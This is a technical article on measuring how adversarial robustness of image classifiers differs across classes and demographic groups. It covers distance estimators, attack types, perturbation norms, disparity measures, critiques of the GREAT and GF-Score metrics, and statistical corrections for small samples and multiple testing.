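$$\Pr\{d_\theta(x) > \tau \mid x \in P,\; y = \hat{y}\} \approx \Pr\{d_\theta(x) > \tau \mid x \in P',\; y = \hat{y}\}$$

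An attacker with any given budget would then gain nothing by choosing one segment over another. To estimate the curve for a segment, Nanda and colleagues count the inputs that are both correctly classified and further than $\tau$ from the boundary:

$$\hat{I}_P(\tau) = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in P : d_\theta(x) > \tau,\; y = \hat{y}\}|}{|P|}$$

They then summarise the curve by the area under it, $A_P$, and compare it with the area for the other segments:

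$$\sigma(P) = \frac{A_P - A_{\text{others}}}{A_{\text{others}}}$$

A negative score means the segment is less robust than the rest. As printed, the formula adds up the curves of the other segments, which would give each of ten identical classes a score of −0.89. The same notation means an average elsewhere in the paper, so $A_{\text{others}}$ is presumably the area under the average curve.

The area is the average distance from the boundary, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. This makes σ easy to interpret, but it also lets differences between crossing curves cancel out. Segments A and B in the earlier example have the same average distance, 0.6, so σ is zero for both, even though there is a 50-point gap between them at a budget of 0.5 and another in the opposite direction at 0.8. The average also includes distances far beyond what the attacker is allowed. A tester with a definite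 threat model should therefore look at the curves around its budget and treat σ as a summary.

#### The denominator

The definition covers only correctly classified inputs, but the estimator divides by all the inputs in the segment, so a group with low clean accuracy looks less robust even if its correctly classified members are just as hard to attack. Suppose the model classifies 90% of one group and 60% of another correctly, and the correctly classified inputs in both are equally far from the boundary. By the definition there is no bias, but the estimator gives the second group a score of 0.6 / 0.9 − 1 = −0.33.

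This could matter a good deal for their results on faces, because the networks predicted age groups with only 66% to 71% accuracy on one dataset and 46% to 51% on the other. It is easy to correct by dividing each curve by its height at $\tau = 0$, which is normally the segment's clean accuracy. The result is the quantity in the definition.

#### Estimating the distance

For multinomial logistic regression, a simple model with straight boundaries, the distance can be calculated exactly. If the score for class $j$ is $w_j^\top x + b_j$, a correctly classified input has an ℓ2 distance of

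$$d_\theta(x) = \min_{j \neq y} \frac{(w_y - w_j)^\top x + b_y - b_j}{\lVert w_y - w_j \rVert_2}$$

This is impractical for a deep network, whose boundaries are far more complicated. Nanda and colleagues used two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, to get upper bounds. For lower bounds, they used randomized smoothing, which averages the model's outputs over many noisy copies of an input and calculates a certified radius for the averaged answer.

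In principle, the two kinds of bound can together prove that a gap exists. If an attack shows that the average distance in one segment is at most 0.4, and a certificate shows that it is at least 0.5 in another, the first segment must be weaker. Two upper bounds can't prove this, because the attack may have worked better on one segment. However, smoothing changes the model, so its radii apply to the smoothed version and not to the network that was attacked.

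The researchers checked how often the methods agreed on whether a segment was more or less robust than the rest. They used 151 segments from five datasets, and 130 of those segments were classes or groups of classes in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Comparison | Same sign of σ |
|---|---|
| DeepFool and exact distance | 125 of 151 (83%) |
| Carlini-Wagner and exact distance | 125 of 151 (83%) |
| Smoothing and exact distance | 101 of 151 (67%) |
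| DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, on five deep networks | 708 of 755 (94%) |

The attacks usually got the direction of the bias right, but they were wrong for about one segment in six, on a model with much simpler boundaries than a deep network. Smoothing was considerably less reliable, given that guessing would give the right sign about half the time. Both attacks follow gradients and measure ℓ2 distance, so masked gradients could mislead them in the same way, and their 94% agreement is therefore only limited reassurance. On the classes of CIFAR-100, smoothing agreed with the attacks only 54% of the time, though Nanda and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from that comparison because the methods test different models.

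The sign also leaves out the size of the difference. The counts therefore give the same weight to a disagreement about a segment with a score near zero as to one about a segment with a large score, although only the second matters much.

#### Results for faces

UTKFace is a set of face photographs with labels for age, sex and race. The models had to predict which of five age groups a person belonged to. Under both the attacks and smoothing, all the networks tended to be less robust for people labelled "black" and people aged 40 to 60 than for the rest, while they were more robust for people labelled "asian" and those aged 0 to 15. The results for ages 15 to 25 and over 60 varied from one network to another. The logistic regression showed a clear disadvantage for "black" but none for "female".

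Adience, another set of face photographs, has labels for age and sex, and the models sorted the faces into eight age groups. Robustness differed somewhat between the age groups but very little between men and women. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues, however, found that attacks on autoencoders damaged images of women more than images of men.

Nanda and colleagues think both the data and the model contribute to the differences between segments. Some segments were weak in every network, which suggests the data is a cause, while the weakness of others varied by network. Networks pretrained on ImageNet showed differences between groups after one pass through the face data. A network trained from scratch showed almost none at that stage, but its accuracy was still close to chance.

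These results are useful evidence that groups can differ, but not of how much. Unequal clean accuracy may account for part of the differences, and neither attack is guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Nanda and colleagues also call predicting age from a face a flawed task, and say they use it only to show that such a bias can exist.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Untargeted attacks count any wrong answer as a success, so they are the natural choice for finding the segments that are easiest to disrupt. Targeted attacks suit a threat model in which only certain mistakes help the attacker, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

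The word "targeted" also describes a way of searching. The targeted attacks in AutoAttack aim at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, but count any wrong answer as a success. This often finds more errors than an untargeted search. In Croce and Hein's comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases for Auto-PGD and 29 of 32 for FAB. On one model, robust accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. Part of the advantage may come from the number of runs, since the targeted versions had nine and the untargeted ones five. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

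*Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) concluded the opposite, that targeted attacks are much weaker. In its tests, an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 84.3% to below 9%, while the targeted version reduced it by less than one percentage point. A technical failure is the more likely explanation for the targeted result. Requiring a particular wrong answer does make an attack harder, but this attack has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, so it should nearly always succeed against an undefended network.

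For a fixed model and budget, the true untargeted success rate for a class is at least as high as the rate for its easiest target and no higher than the sum of the rates for all its targets. If an attacker can turn 20% of cat images into "dog", 20% into "frog" and none into anything else, the untargeted rate is 20% if the two sets of images are identical and 40% if they don't overlap. The difference between targeted and untargeted success rates can be large in practice. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that a version of one team's targeted attack usually missed the chosen class but still produced some other wrong answer.

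A full targeted test produces one result for each pair of original and target classes, or 90 results for CIFAR-10 and 999,000 for ImageNet. Averaging over the targets shows which classes are easy to attack, and averaging over the original classes shows which are easy to imitate. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017), which changed a single pixel of each image, found that dogs and cats were an especially vulnerable pair and that classes easy to attack were probably also easy to imitate.

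Some classes are much harder to imitate than others. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), an attack on a CIFAR-100 model succeeded 90.9% of the time when the target was "bicycle" and 26.5% when it was "road". The paper attributes this to the model recognising some classes by features such as colour, which are hard to reproduce with a small perturbation. If a tester gives each segment a different mix of targets, the segments with easy targets will look more vulnerable. Using the same target for all segments, or every possible target for each, avoids this problem.

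### The choice of norm

Which segment is weakest can also depend on how the perturbation is measured. With a straight boundary between two classes, for example, if an input's score for one class leads the other by $m$ and the classes' weights differ by $w$, the input's distance to the boundary is $m / \lVert w \rVert_2$ under ℓ2 and $m / \lVert w \rVert_1$ under ℓ∞, where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w$.

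Suppose there are two classes of four-pixel images. For the first class, only one pixel matters, with $w = (2, 0, 0, 0)$ and a margin of 1, so the distance is 0.5 under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. For the second, all four pixels matter, with $w = (1, 1, 1, 1)$ and a margin of 1.2, so the distance is 0.6 under ℓ2 but 0.3 under ℓ∞. The first class is weaker under ℓ2 and the second under ℓ∞, because an ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel by the full budget.

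There is good evidence that a whole model's robustness depends on the norm. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) proves that, in general, no single decision boundary can be the most robust under every norm, and mentions a model with 80% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and 8% under ℓ∞ attacks. The successful perturbations can also differ considerably between norms. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019), none of the perturbed images from ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes, fell within the ℓ∞ budget, and none from ℓ∞ attacks fell within the ℓ1 budget.

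There is less evidence about individual classes. The RobustBench analysis found that "deer" lost far more accuracy under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2, so at least one class can change rank. The weakest and strongest classes may be more stable. "Cat" was the weakest and "automobile" the strongest under the ℓ∞ attacks of Tian and colleagues, and the same two classes most often came last and first in the certified ℓ2 scores of Shah and colleagues. This is only weak evidence, because the two studies used different models and different kinds of measurement. If an attacker could use either kind of perturbation, the tester should run both attacks on every segment and count an input as robust only if both attacks fail.

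## Measuring the gap between segments

Attacking every segment gives the tester a robust accuracy for each one, $R_1$ to $R_K$. Ten classes are few enough to report individually, but with 1,000 classes, or when comparing many models, most people want a single number. The usual measures often disagree about which of two models has more even robust accuracy across segments, so it helps to know what each measure leaves out.

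### The weakest classes

Worst-class robust accuracy, $\min_k R_k$, is the natural measure when the attacker can choose which class to attack. It ignores the other classes, so a model with 20% robust accuracy on one class and 60% on the rest scores the same as a model with 20% on every class.

It is also unstable when classes are small. CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, has 100 test images per class, and Tiny-ImageNet has 50, so a single image moves a class by one or two points. For this reason, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, report the mean of the worst 10% of classes on these datasets:

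$$W_{10} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} R_{(i)}, \qquad m = K/10$$

where $R_{(1)}$ is the lowest robust accuracy, $R_{(2)}$ the next lowest, and so on. On CIFAR-100 this covers ten classes and 1,000 images. The price is that a mean of 5% could describe ten classes at 5% each, or five at 10% and five with no robustness at all.

Neither measure shows how much accuracy the other classes lost when the worst classes improved. In one comparison by Zhao and colleagues, WAT, a training method that focuses on the worst class, reached a worst-10% mean of 3.8% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. RSLAD, which isn't designed to balance the classes, reached 3.7%. But WAT's average robust accuracy was 17.5%, compared with 26.5% for RSLAD.

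### Measures of spread

The other common measures describe how far apart the classes are. The simplest is the gap between the best and the worst class, $\max_k R_k - \min_k R_k$. The standard deviation uses all the classes:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (R_k - \bar{R})^2}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean over classes. Dividing it by the mean gives the normalized standard deviation, $\mathrm{NSD} = \mathrm{SD}/\bar{R}$. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, is also relative to the mean:

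$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} |R_i - R_j|}{2K^2 \bar{R}}$$

The Gini coefficient is half the average absolute difference between the values of two randomly drawn classes, divided by the mean value. It is zero when all classes have the same value, and its maximum with ten classes is 0.9.

The opening example, with nine classes at 53% and one at 23%, shows how little these measures can reveal. The table compares it with two other models that also average 50%.

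| Robust accuracy by class | Worst class | Gap | SD | NSD | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 53%, one at 23% | 23% | 30 points | 9 points | 0.18 | 0.054 |
| Nine at 47%, one at 77% | 47% | 30 points | 9 points | 0.18 | 0.054 |
| Five at 41%, five at 59% | 41% | 18 points | 9 points | 0.18 | 0.090 |

The first two models score the same on every measure of spread, although one has a very vulnerable class and the other has an unusually robust one. Only the worst-class figure distinguishes them. The third model is the most even by the gap but the least even by the Gini coefficient, because the gap depends only on the two extreme classes, while the Gini coefficient uses the differences between all pairs of classes.

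This happens with real models too. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two methods, TRADES and BAT. Average robust accuracy under AutoAttack was practically the same, at 48.17% for TRADES and 48.18% for BAT. BAT was slightly fairer as measured by NSD (0.341 against 0.350), but its worst class had a robust accuracy of only 20.7%, compared with 25.9% for TRADES.

The gap has two further problems. It tends to grow with the number of classes, because an added class can widen the range but never narrow it. A gap on ImageNet therefore can't be compared with one on CIFAR-10. The gap also widens when only the strongest class improves. All the measures of spread weight segments equally, regardless of size. This is fine for balanced classes, but when segments are unequal, a tiny subgroup can dominate the result.

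### Absolute and relative differences

A model that fails on everything has a gap and a standard deviation of zero. Zhao and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 had 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, so by either measure it treated all ten classes equally. They left its NSD blank because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

The NSD divides the standard deviation by the mean, which is meant to stop very weak models from looking fair. Under the weaker one-step attack, the undefended network averaged 18.6% with an NSD of 0.436, while standard adversarial training averaged 56.7% with an NSD of 0.283. The standard deviations are therefore about 8 and 16 points, so the undefended network is more even in absolute terms but less even relative to its mean.

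Relative measures give different results depending on whether they use robust accuracy or failure rate. Suppose one model has robust accuracies of 90% and 98% on two classes, and another has 20% and 28%. The standard deviation is 4 points in both. Relative to mean robust accuracy, the first model is more even, with an NSD of 0.04 against 0.17. Relative to the mean failure rate, it is much less even, at 0.67 against 0.05, since attacks succeed five times as often on its weaker class as on its stronger one. The gap and the standard deviation are the same whether they are calculated from accuracy or failure rate.

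Zhao and colleagues treat NSD as a combined measure of fairness and robustness because a higher mean lowers it, but a lower NSD doesn't reliably indicate a better model. In one of their experiments, they compared two ways of setting a training parameter for each class. Under AutoAttack, the manual version had a lower NSD than the other (0.251 against 0.256), but also lower average accuracy (45.3% against 50.3%) and lower worst-class accuracy (24.4% against 31.0%). They preferred the other version, as almost any operator probably would.

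### All inputs or only the correct ones

The measures above can be applied to attack success rates as well as to robust accuracy, and the two can rank segments in opposite orders. If $C_k$ is the clean accuracy of class $k$, its attack success rate is

$$A_k = 1 - \frac{R_k}{C_k}$$

Suppose class A has a clean accuracy of 90% and a robust accuracy of 45%, and class B has 60% and 36%. Class B has the lower robust accuracy, but class A has the higher attack success rate, because the attack succeeds on 50% of the correctly classified inputs in class A and 40% of those in class B.

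Robust accuracy measures how often the model is right under attack, which an operator needs to know before relying on its answers. The attack success rate isolates the effect of the attack by measuring how often an attacker can overturn an answer that would otherwise have been right. The distinction matters when choosing a repair, because the model already misclassifies 40% of class B inputs without an attack, and better ordinary training might help that class more than a defence would.

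The attack success rate can also rise when a model improves. If class B's clean accuracy went up to 80%, but the attack succeeded on all the newly correct inputs, robust accuracy would stay at 36% and the attack success rate would rise from 40% to 55%. Reporting clean and robust accuracy for every segment avoids this confusion, and readers can still calculate the attack success rate from the two figures.

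The same reversal occurs between whole models. In Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10, the AdaAD method has slightly higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack than CFA, 50.9% against 50.4%. Its clean accuracy is also higher, 84.7% against 78.6%, so the attack overturned 40% of AdaAD's correct answers and 36% of CFA's.

### A score based on confidence

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, proposed a much cheaper measure that needs no attack. It uses the difference between the model's confidence in the correct class, $f_y$, and its confidence in the most likely wrong one:

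$$g(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}} \, \max\left\{ f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x),\; 0 \right\}$$

Each confidence lies between 0 and 1. If the model gives the correct class 0.8 and the next-highest class 0.3, the score is 1.253 × 0.5, or about 0.63. A misclassified image scores zero. Li and colleagues interpret the score as a lower bound on the ℓ2 perturbation needed to change the model's prediction. They average it over images from a generative model, which produces new images of a requested class. These images stand in for the unknown distribution of real ones.

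The score's main attraction is its speed. On the largest CIFAR-10 models, it took less than 0.04 seconds per image, while AutoAttack took about 60 seconds. The score's ranking of 17 CIFAR-10 models had a rank correlation of 0.66 with their RobustBench ranking (1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order). This rose to 0.90 after Li and colleagues adjusted the score using the results of Carlini-Wagner attacks. Agreement with AutoAttack on the same generated images was weaker, at 0.37 before the adjustment and 0.69 after.

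The score needs only the model's output, so Li and colleagues could apply it to six face-analysis services that predict gender. They generated 500 faces for each of four groups: old, young, with glasses and without glasses. All six services scored lower on faces with glasses than on faces without them. BetaFace had the largest difference, scoring 0.547 with glasses and 0.973 without. All six scored lower on young faces than on old ones. As a check, they ran a short Square Attack on one service, DeepFace. Its robust accuracy was 65.8% with glasses and 89.0% without, in line with the scores.

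This is a useful demonstration of segmented testing on a system whose internals are hidden, but it doesn't show that glasses make a face easier to attack. Misclassified images count as zero, so a service that makes more mistakes on people with glasses would also get a lower score. The gender labels came from another classifier, whose mistakes on faces with glasses would lower the score too.

### GF-Score

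Shah and colleagues turned this measure into a class-by-class one in April 2026. Their GF-Score averages $g$ separately over the $n_k$ images of each class:

$$\hat{\Omega}_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\, y_i = k} g(x_i)$$

As with robust accuracy, the average of the class scores, weighted by class size, equals the overall score. They use the class scores to calculate the gap, the Gini coefficient, the worst-class score and a penalised mean, $\bar{\Omega} - \lambda \cdot \text{gap}$, with λ set to 0.5. They also bound the sampling error of the class scores and the gap.

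Shah and colleagues applied it to 22 adversarially trained models, 17 for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. "Cat" had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and "dog" in the other four, which they attribute partly to cats and dogs looking alike. "Automobile" was the strongest class in ten models, "horse" in five and "truck" in two. These 17 results agree closely, but they aren't independent. Four of the models come from a single paper on data augmentation, for example, and all 17 were trained to recognise the same ten classes.

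The penalised mean is the least useful of the four measures. If a model's strongest class out of ten improves by 0.1 and nothing else changes, the mean rises by 0.01 and the penalty by 0.05, so the model's score falls even though no class got worse. With $K$ classes, this happens whenever λ is greater than $1/K$. On ImageNet, the penalty made all five models' scores negative and left their order unchanged.

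#### Are more robust models less equal?

Shah and colleagues conclude that models with higher overall scores tend to have larger differences between classes, and suggest that raising overall robustness may make models less fair. This conclusion depends on how the differences are measured, as two models from their results show.

| Model | Mean | Worst class | Best class | Gap | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
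| Gowal_extra | 0.480 | 0.288 | 0.636 | 0.348 | 0.138 |
| Rice2020 | 0.117 | 0.031 | 0.231 | 0.200 | 0.309 |

Gowal_extra is less equal than Rice2020 when measured by the gap, but much more equal when measured by the Gini coefficient, because its best class scores about twice as high as its worst, while Rice2020's best class scores more than seven times as high as its worst. Every class is also better off in Gowal_extra despite the larger gap, since its weakest class scores higher than Rice2020's strongest.

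The reversal holds across the whole table. For the 17 CIFAR-10 models, the mean score has a rank correlation of +0.90 with the gap and −0.81 with the Gini coefficient. The model with the highest mean, 0.526, has the lowest Gini coefficient. Replacing the mean score with robust accuracy under AutoAttack weakens the correlations to +0.60 and −0.67. The five ImageNet models show the same pattern.

Part of the increase in the gap is expected from higher scores alone. If every class score doubled, the gap would double too, while the Gini coefficient would stay the same. The gap still matters if the scores really are distances, because an attacker then gains more by switching to the weakest class when the gap is 0.35 than when it is 0.20. But "less equal" is misleading without "in absolute terms".

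The worst-class score is more relevant to whether greater robustness harms weak classes. Its rank correlation with the mean is +0.93, so the weakest class usually does better in more robust models. Because this correlation compares different models, it doesn't establish what would happen to the weakest class if a developer made a single model more robust.

#### Temperature

The scores depend on the temperature $T$. The tester divides the model's raw outputs by $T$ before converting them to confidences. Changing $T$ doesn't affect the model's answers or decision boundaries, but it can change which class looks weakest.

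In a two-class softmax model, the difference in confidence between the correct class and the other class is $\tanh(\Delta/2T)$, where $\Delta$ is the correct class's lead in raw score and $T$ is the softmax temperature. Suppose the lead is 2 on every image in one segment, while in another it is 10 on half the images and 0.5 on the rest. At $T = 1$, the average differences are 0.76 and 0.62, so the second segment looks weaker. At $T = 5$, they are 0.20 and 0.41, so the first looks weaker.

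The choice of conversion also matters. Li and colleagues tried four conversions on the CIFAR-10 models and tuned the temperature of each. The rank correlation with RobustBench ranged from −0.50 for softmax to +0.90 for softmax combined with sigmoid, which treats each class separately. Shah and colleagues use sigmoid for CIFAR-10 and softmax for ImageNet.

The effect of temperature also casts doubt on the claim that the score is certified. As $T$ approaches zero, the score of every correctly classified image approaches 1.253. A model with 95% clean accuracy would then have a mean score of 1.19, even if an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could overturn all its answers. A real lower bound on the perturbation could not exceed 0.5 in that case. The problem seems to be in the proof, which limits how much the average score changes when one shifts the generative model's random inputs, and then applies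 that limit to changes in the images themselves. On 20 generated images that Li and colleagues checked, the score stayed below the perturbation found by an attack, but low scores will do that whether or not they are valid bounds. It is safer to read the score as a measure of confidence that often goes together with robustness.

Low confidence can have other causes. If two ImageNet labels are near-duplicates, such as "laptop" and "notebook", the model may split its confidence between them, and both classes will score close to zero even if it is hard to make the model mistake a laptop for anything else. Two of the ImageNet models had a class whose score rounded to 0.000. Shah and colleagues describe this as zero certified robustness, but a class the model usually gets wrong without any attack would produce the same result.

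#### Generated images

A generative model may produce clearer or less varied images than a camera does. Li and colleagues also scored the 17 CIFAR-10 models on 500 real test images, where 15 scored lower than on generated images and two scored the same. A class-by-class test could mislead if the generator is better at some classes than at others. For example, if it produced typical, easily recognised trucks but blurry cats, the test would show a gap between the two classes that might not appear with real images.

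Shah and colleagues list the generator's quality among their method's limitations. But they probably used the real test set for CIFAR-10, because their averages are much closer to Li and colleagues' results on real images than to those on generated ones. If so, the generator's quality doesn't affect their finding about cats.

#### Calibration and ImageNet

To avoid running attacks, Shah and colleagues choose the temperature at which the ranking of models by score agrees best with their ranking by clean accuracy. This assumes that models with higher clean accuracy also tend to be more robust, at least among models with similar defences. That assumption is doubtful, because across the 11 adversarially trained ResNet-18 models that Zhao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack is only 0.15.

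Shah and colleagues report that this calibration raised the scores' correlation with the RobustBench ranking on CIFAR-10 from 0.662 to 0.871. Their published uncalibrated scores reproduce the 0.662, but the calibrated ones give about 0.52, which would mean that calibration made the ranking worse. Perhaps 0.871 is the correlation with clean accuracy, which the search maximises, or the table contains an error. The discrepancy doesn't affect the gaps and Gini coefficients, which come from the uncalibrated scores.

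On ImageNet, they report that calibration raised the correlation from 0.9 to a perfect 1.0. With five models, that means swapping one neighbouring pair, whose uncalibrated scores were 0.446 and 0.444. RobustBench has no ℓ2 ranking for ImageNet, so both papers compare a score meant to measure ℓ2 robustness with robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. Agreement between the two could be a good sign, but five models are too few to tell, and agreement across models doesn't show whether the score ranks the 1,000 classes correctly.

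The score is probably most useful for deciding where to attack first. Computing it takes one forward pass per image, a tiny fraction of the compute a thorough attack needs. A tester could score every class, attack the lowest-scoring ones thoroughly, and attack a random sample of the others to estimate how many weak classes the score missed.

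## Telling a weak segment from a small sample

A test set contains only a small share of the images a model will have to classify, so a segment's measured robust accuracy depends partly on which images were included. The resulting error is small for a class with 1,000 test images, but with only 50 it can make an ordinary class look like the weakest one.

### The error in one segment

Suppose the $n$ test images are a random sample from the segment, and the model classifies a share $\hat{R}$ of them correctly under attack. The standard error is

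$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{R}(1 - \hat{R})}{n}}$$

At a robust accuracy of 50%, this is 1.6 points for 1,000 images, 5 points for 100 and 7.1 points for 50.

The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of $\hat{R}$. It works badly near 0%, where the weakest segments are. If 2 of 50 images survive the attack, the interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%. If none survive, its width is zero, which wrongly implies certainty.

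The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true value $R$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, with the standard error calculated from $R$ instead of $\hat{R}$:

$$\frac{1}{1 + z^2/n}\left(\hat{R} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{R}(1-\hat{R})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right), \qquad z = 1.96$$

The 95% Wilson interval runs from 1.1% to 13.5% for 2 of 50 images, and from 0% to 7.1% for 0 of 50. The weak class in the opening example, with 23% robust accuracy, has an interval of 20.5% to 25.7% if it contains 1,000 images and 15.8% to 32.2% if it contains 100.

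Confidence intervals for attack success rates are often wider than those computed on all of a class's images, because the rate excludes images the model already misclassifies without an attack. If a class has 50 images and 60% clean accuracy, only 30 images count. These intervals also don't include the error from using a weak attack, which a larger sample can't correct.

### The lowest of many estimates

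These intervals are valid for a segment the tester picked before seeing the results. But the lowest of many estimates is usually too low, as in the earlier example of 32 equally robust cells.

To see how large the effect is, suppose that $K$ classes have the same true robust accuracy $R$ and $n$ images each. Each estimate is then approximately $R + \mathrm{SE} \cdot Z_k$, where the $Z_k$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. All $K$ draws fall below $z$ with probability $\Phi(z)^K$, so the expected value of the largest is

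$$e_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, K \, \varphi(z) \, \Phi(z)^{K-1} \, dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution. By symmetry, the expected value of the smallest is $-e_K$, and the expected gap between the best and the worst class is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \hat{R}_k - \min_k \hat{R}_k\right] \approx 2 e_K \sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

The value of $e_K$ is 1.54 for 10 classes, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The results below assume that every class has a true robust accuracy of 50%.

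| Test set | Standard error | Expected lowest class | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes of 1,000 images (CIFAR-10) | 1.6 points | 47.6% | 5 points |
| 100 classes of 100 images (CIFAR-100) | 5.0 points | 37.5% | 25 points |
| 1,000 classes of 50 images (ImageNet) | 7.1 points | 27.1% | 46 points |

An exact calculation for the last row gives 45 points, so the normal approximation is accurate enough here. An ImageNet model with an average of 50% could show a gap of 46 points between its best and worst classes even if all classes were equally robust.

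On CIFAR-10, noise is a much less likely explanation for the differences between classes. For the TRADES model that Zhao and colleagues tested, the class results have a standard deviation of about 17 points, more than ten times the sampling error.

Averaging the worst 10% of classes reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In the CIFAR-100 example, that average would be about 41%, although the true figure is 50%.

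#### Worst-group accuracy as groups multiply

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) analysed this effect in *Stylized Meta-Album*, a benchmark that doesn't involve adversarial attacks. They redrew photographs in various visual styles and treated each combination of subject and style as a group, so that $K$ subjects and $K$ styles give $K^2$ groups. If the group accuracies are independent, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they put the expected minimum at

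$$\mu - \sigma\sqrt{2 \log K^2}$$

This approximation overstates the drop. For 100 groups it gives 3.03 standard deviations, compared with 2.51 for normally distributed accuracies. The minimum still falls as the number of groups grows, even if all the groups are alike. Mussard and colleagues also point out that a larger collection is more likely to include a group that really is hard, so a low minimum can come from chance or from a hard group.

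Their experiments show that relying on the minimum can lead a developer to choose worse training settings. They compared choosing settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with choosing them by the average accuracy of the three worst groups. With 64 groups, the three-group average led to higher worst-group accuracy on test data for five of six datasets. On bird images, it gave 94.2%, compared with 84.2% when settings were chosen by the worst group. Even choosing by ordinary average accuracy beat choosing by the worst group on four of the six. With 16 groups, the three-group average was better on only three datasets, and several of the differences were small compared with their error bars.

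### Error bounds for GF-Score

Shah and colleagues provide an error bound for their class scores. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that each image's score lies in a known range, here 0 to 1.253. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every class score is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi \log(2K/\delta)}{4n}}$$

of its true value, where $n$ is the number of images per class. For CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.069. The bound for a difference between two classes, including the gap between the best and the worst, is twice as large, about 0.14.

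That is enough to confirm that the classes differ in most of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, but not to say which class is weakest. The lowest two classes are at most 0.12 apart in every model. The main evidence for "cat" is how often it comes last, which is weaker evidence than it seems if the models were all scored on the same images.

For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of 50 images, the formula gives 0.41, or 0.82 for the gap. (The paper's caption says about 0.35, which doesn't match its formula.) The measured gaps were 1.13 to 1.23, so some of the difference between classes is real. But the lowest class in each model scored almost zero, and the bound doesn't distinguish it from any class that scored below about 0.82. The models' average scores were 0.28 to 0.55, so many classes could be the true weakest, and this evidence doesn't justify naming one.

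### Disparity measures that come out too high

Noise also inflates measures that use all the classes. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common measures of disparity, including the gap and the variance, and found that all six are too high on average. For the variance, they give the exact size of the error:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{V}] = V + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma_k^2$$

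Here $\hat{V}$ is the variance of the measured results, $V$ is the variance of the true ones, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard error for group $k$. The tester can estimate the last term and subtract it, replacing a negative difference with zero.

For 1,000 equally robust ImageNet classes, noise would produce a standard deviation of 7 points and a Gini coefficient of about 0.08. The opening example, in which one class really is weak, has a Gini coefficient of only 0.054.

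The usual way to get an interval for such a measure is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test data with replacement and recalculates the measure each time. But the bootstrap can fail, as Lum and colleagues showed by simulating 100 groups of 50 people with a true accuracy of 80% in every group. Across 1,000 simulations, the 95% intervals for the variance never included the true value of zero, even when the correction above was applied to each new sample. Resampling adds a second layer of noise to figures that are already noisy. When they corrected for both, 99.7% of the intervals included zero.

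The double correction can change the conclusion on real data. For a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the uncorrected intervals indicated that the true positive rate differed between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals for those differences included zero.

### Testing many segments at once

Suppose a tester flags every ImageNet class that scores significantly below an average of 50%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. If all the classes are equally robust, the tester can expect around 50 false alarms.

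The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. But it misses many weak classes. With 1,000 classes of 50 images each, a class has to score about 28 points below the average before the tester can flag it, compared with 12 points for a single test.

Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged segments. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

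$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i \, \alpha}{K}$$

and flags that segment and all those before it. If it flags 40 of the 1,000 classes at α = 0.05, the last of them needs a p-value of at most 0.002, or a score about 20 points below the average. The guarantee applies to the list as a whole, so a particular class on it may still be a false alarm.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, recommend this procedure for flagging weak groups and a stricter one for declaring groups safe, because they consider wrongly flagging a group less harmful than wrongly declaring it safe. The same reasoning suits stress tests, because a false alarm leads to another round of attacks, while testers are unlikely to re-examine a segment that has passed.

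They also test whether a group is worse by more than a stated tolerance, so that they don't flag differences too small to matter. In data on 6,781 defendants scored by COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, they looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the average. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, their method flagged nearly every group of people under 25.

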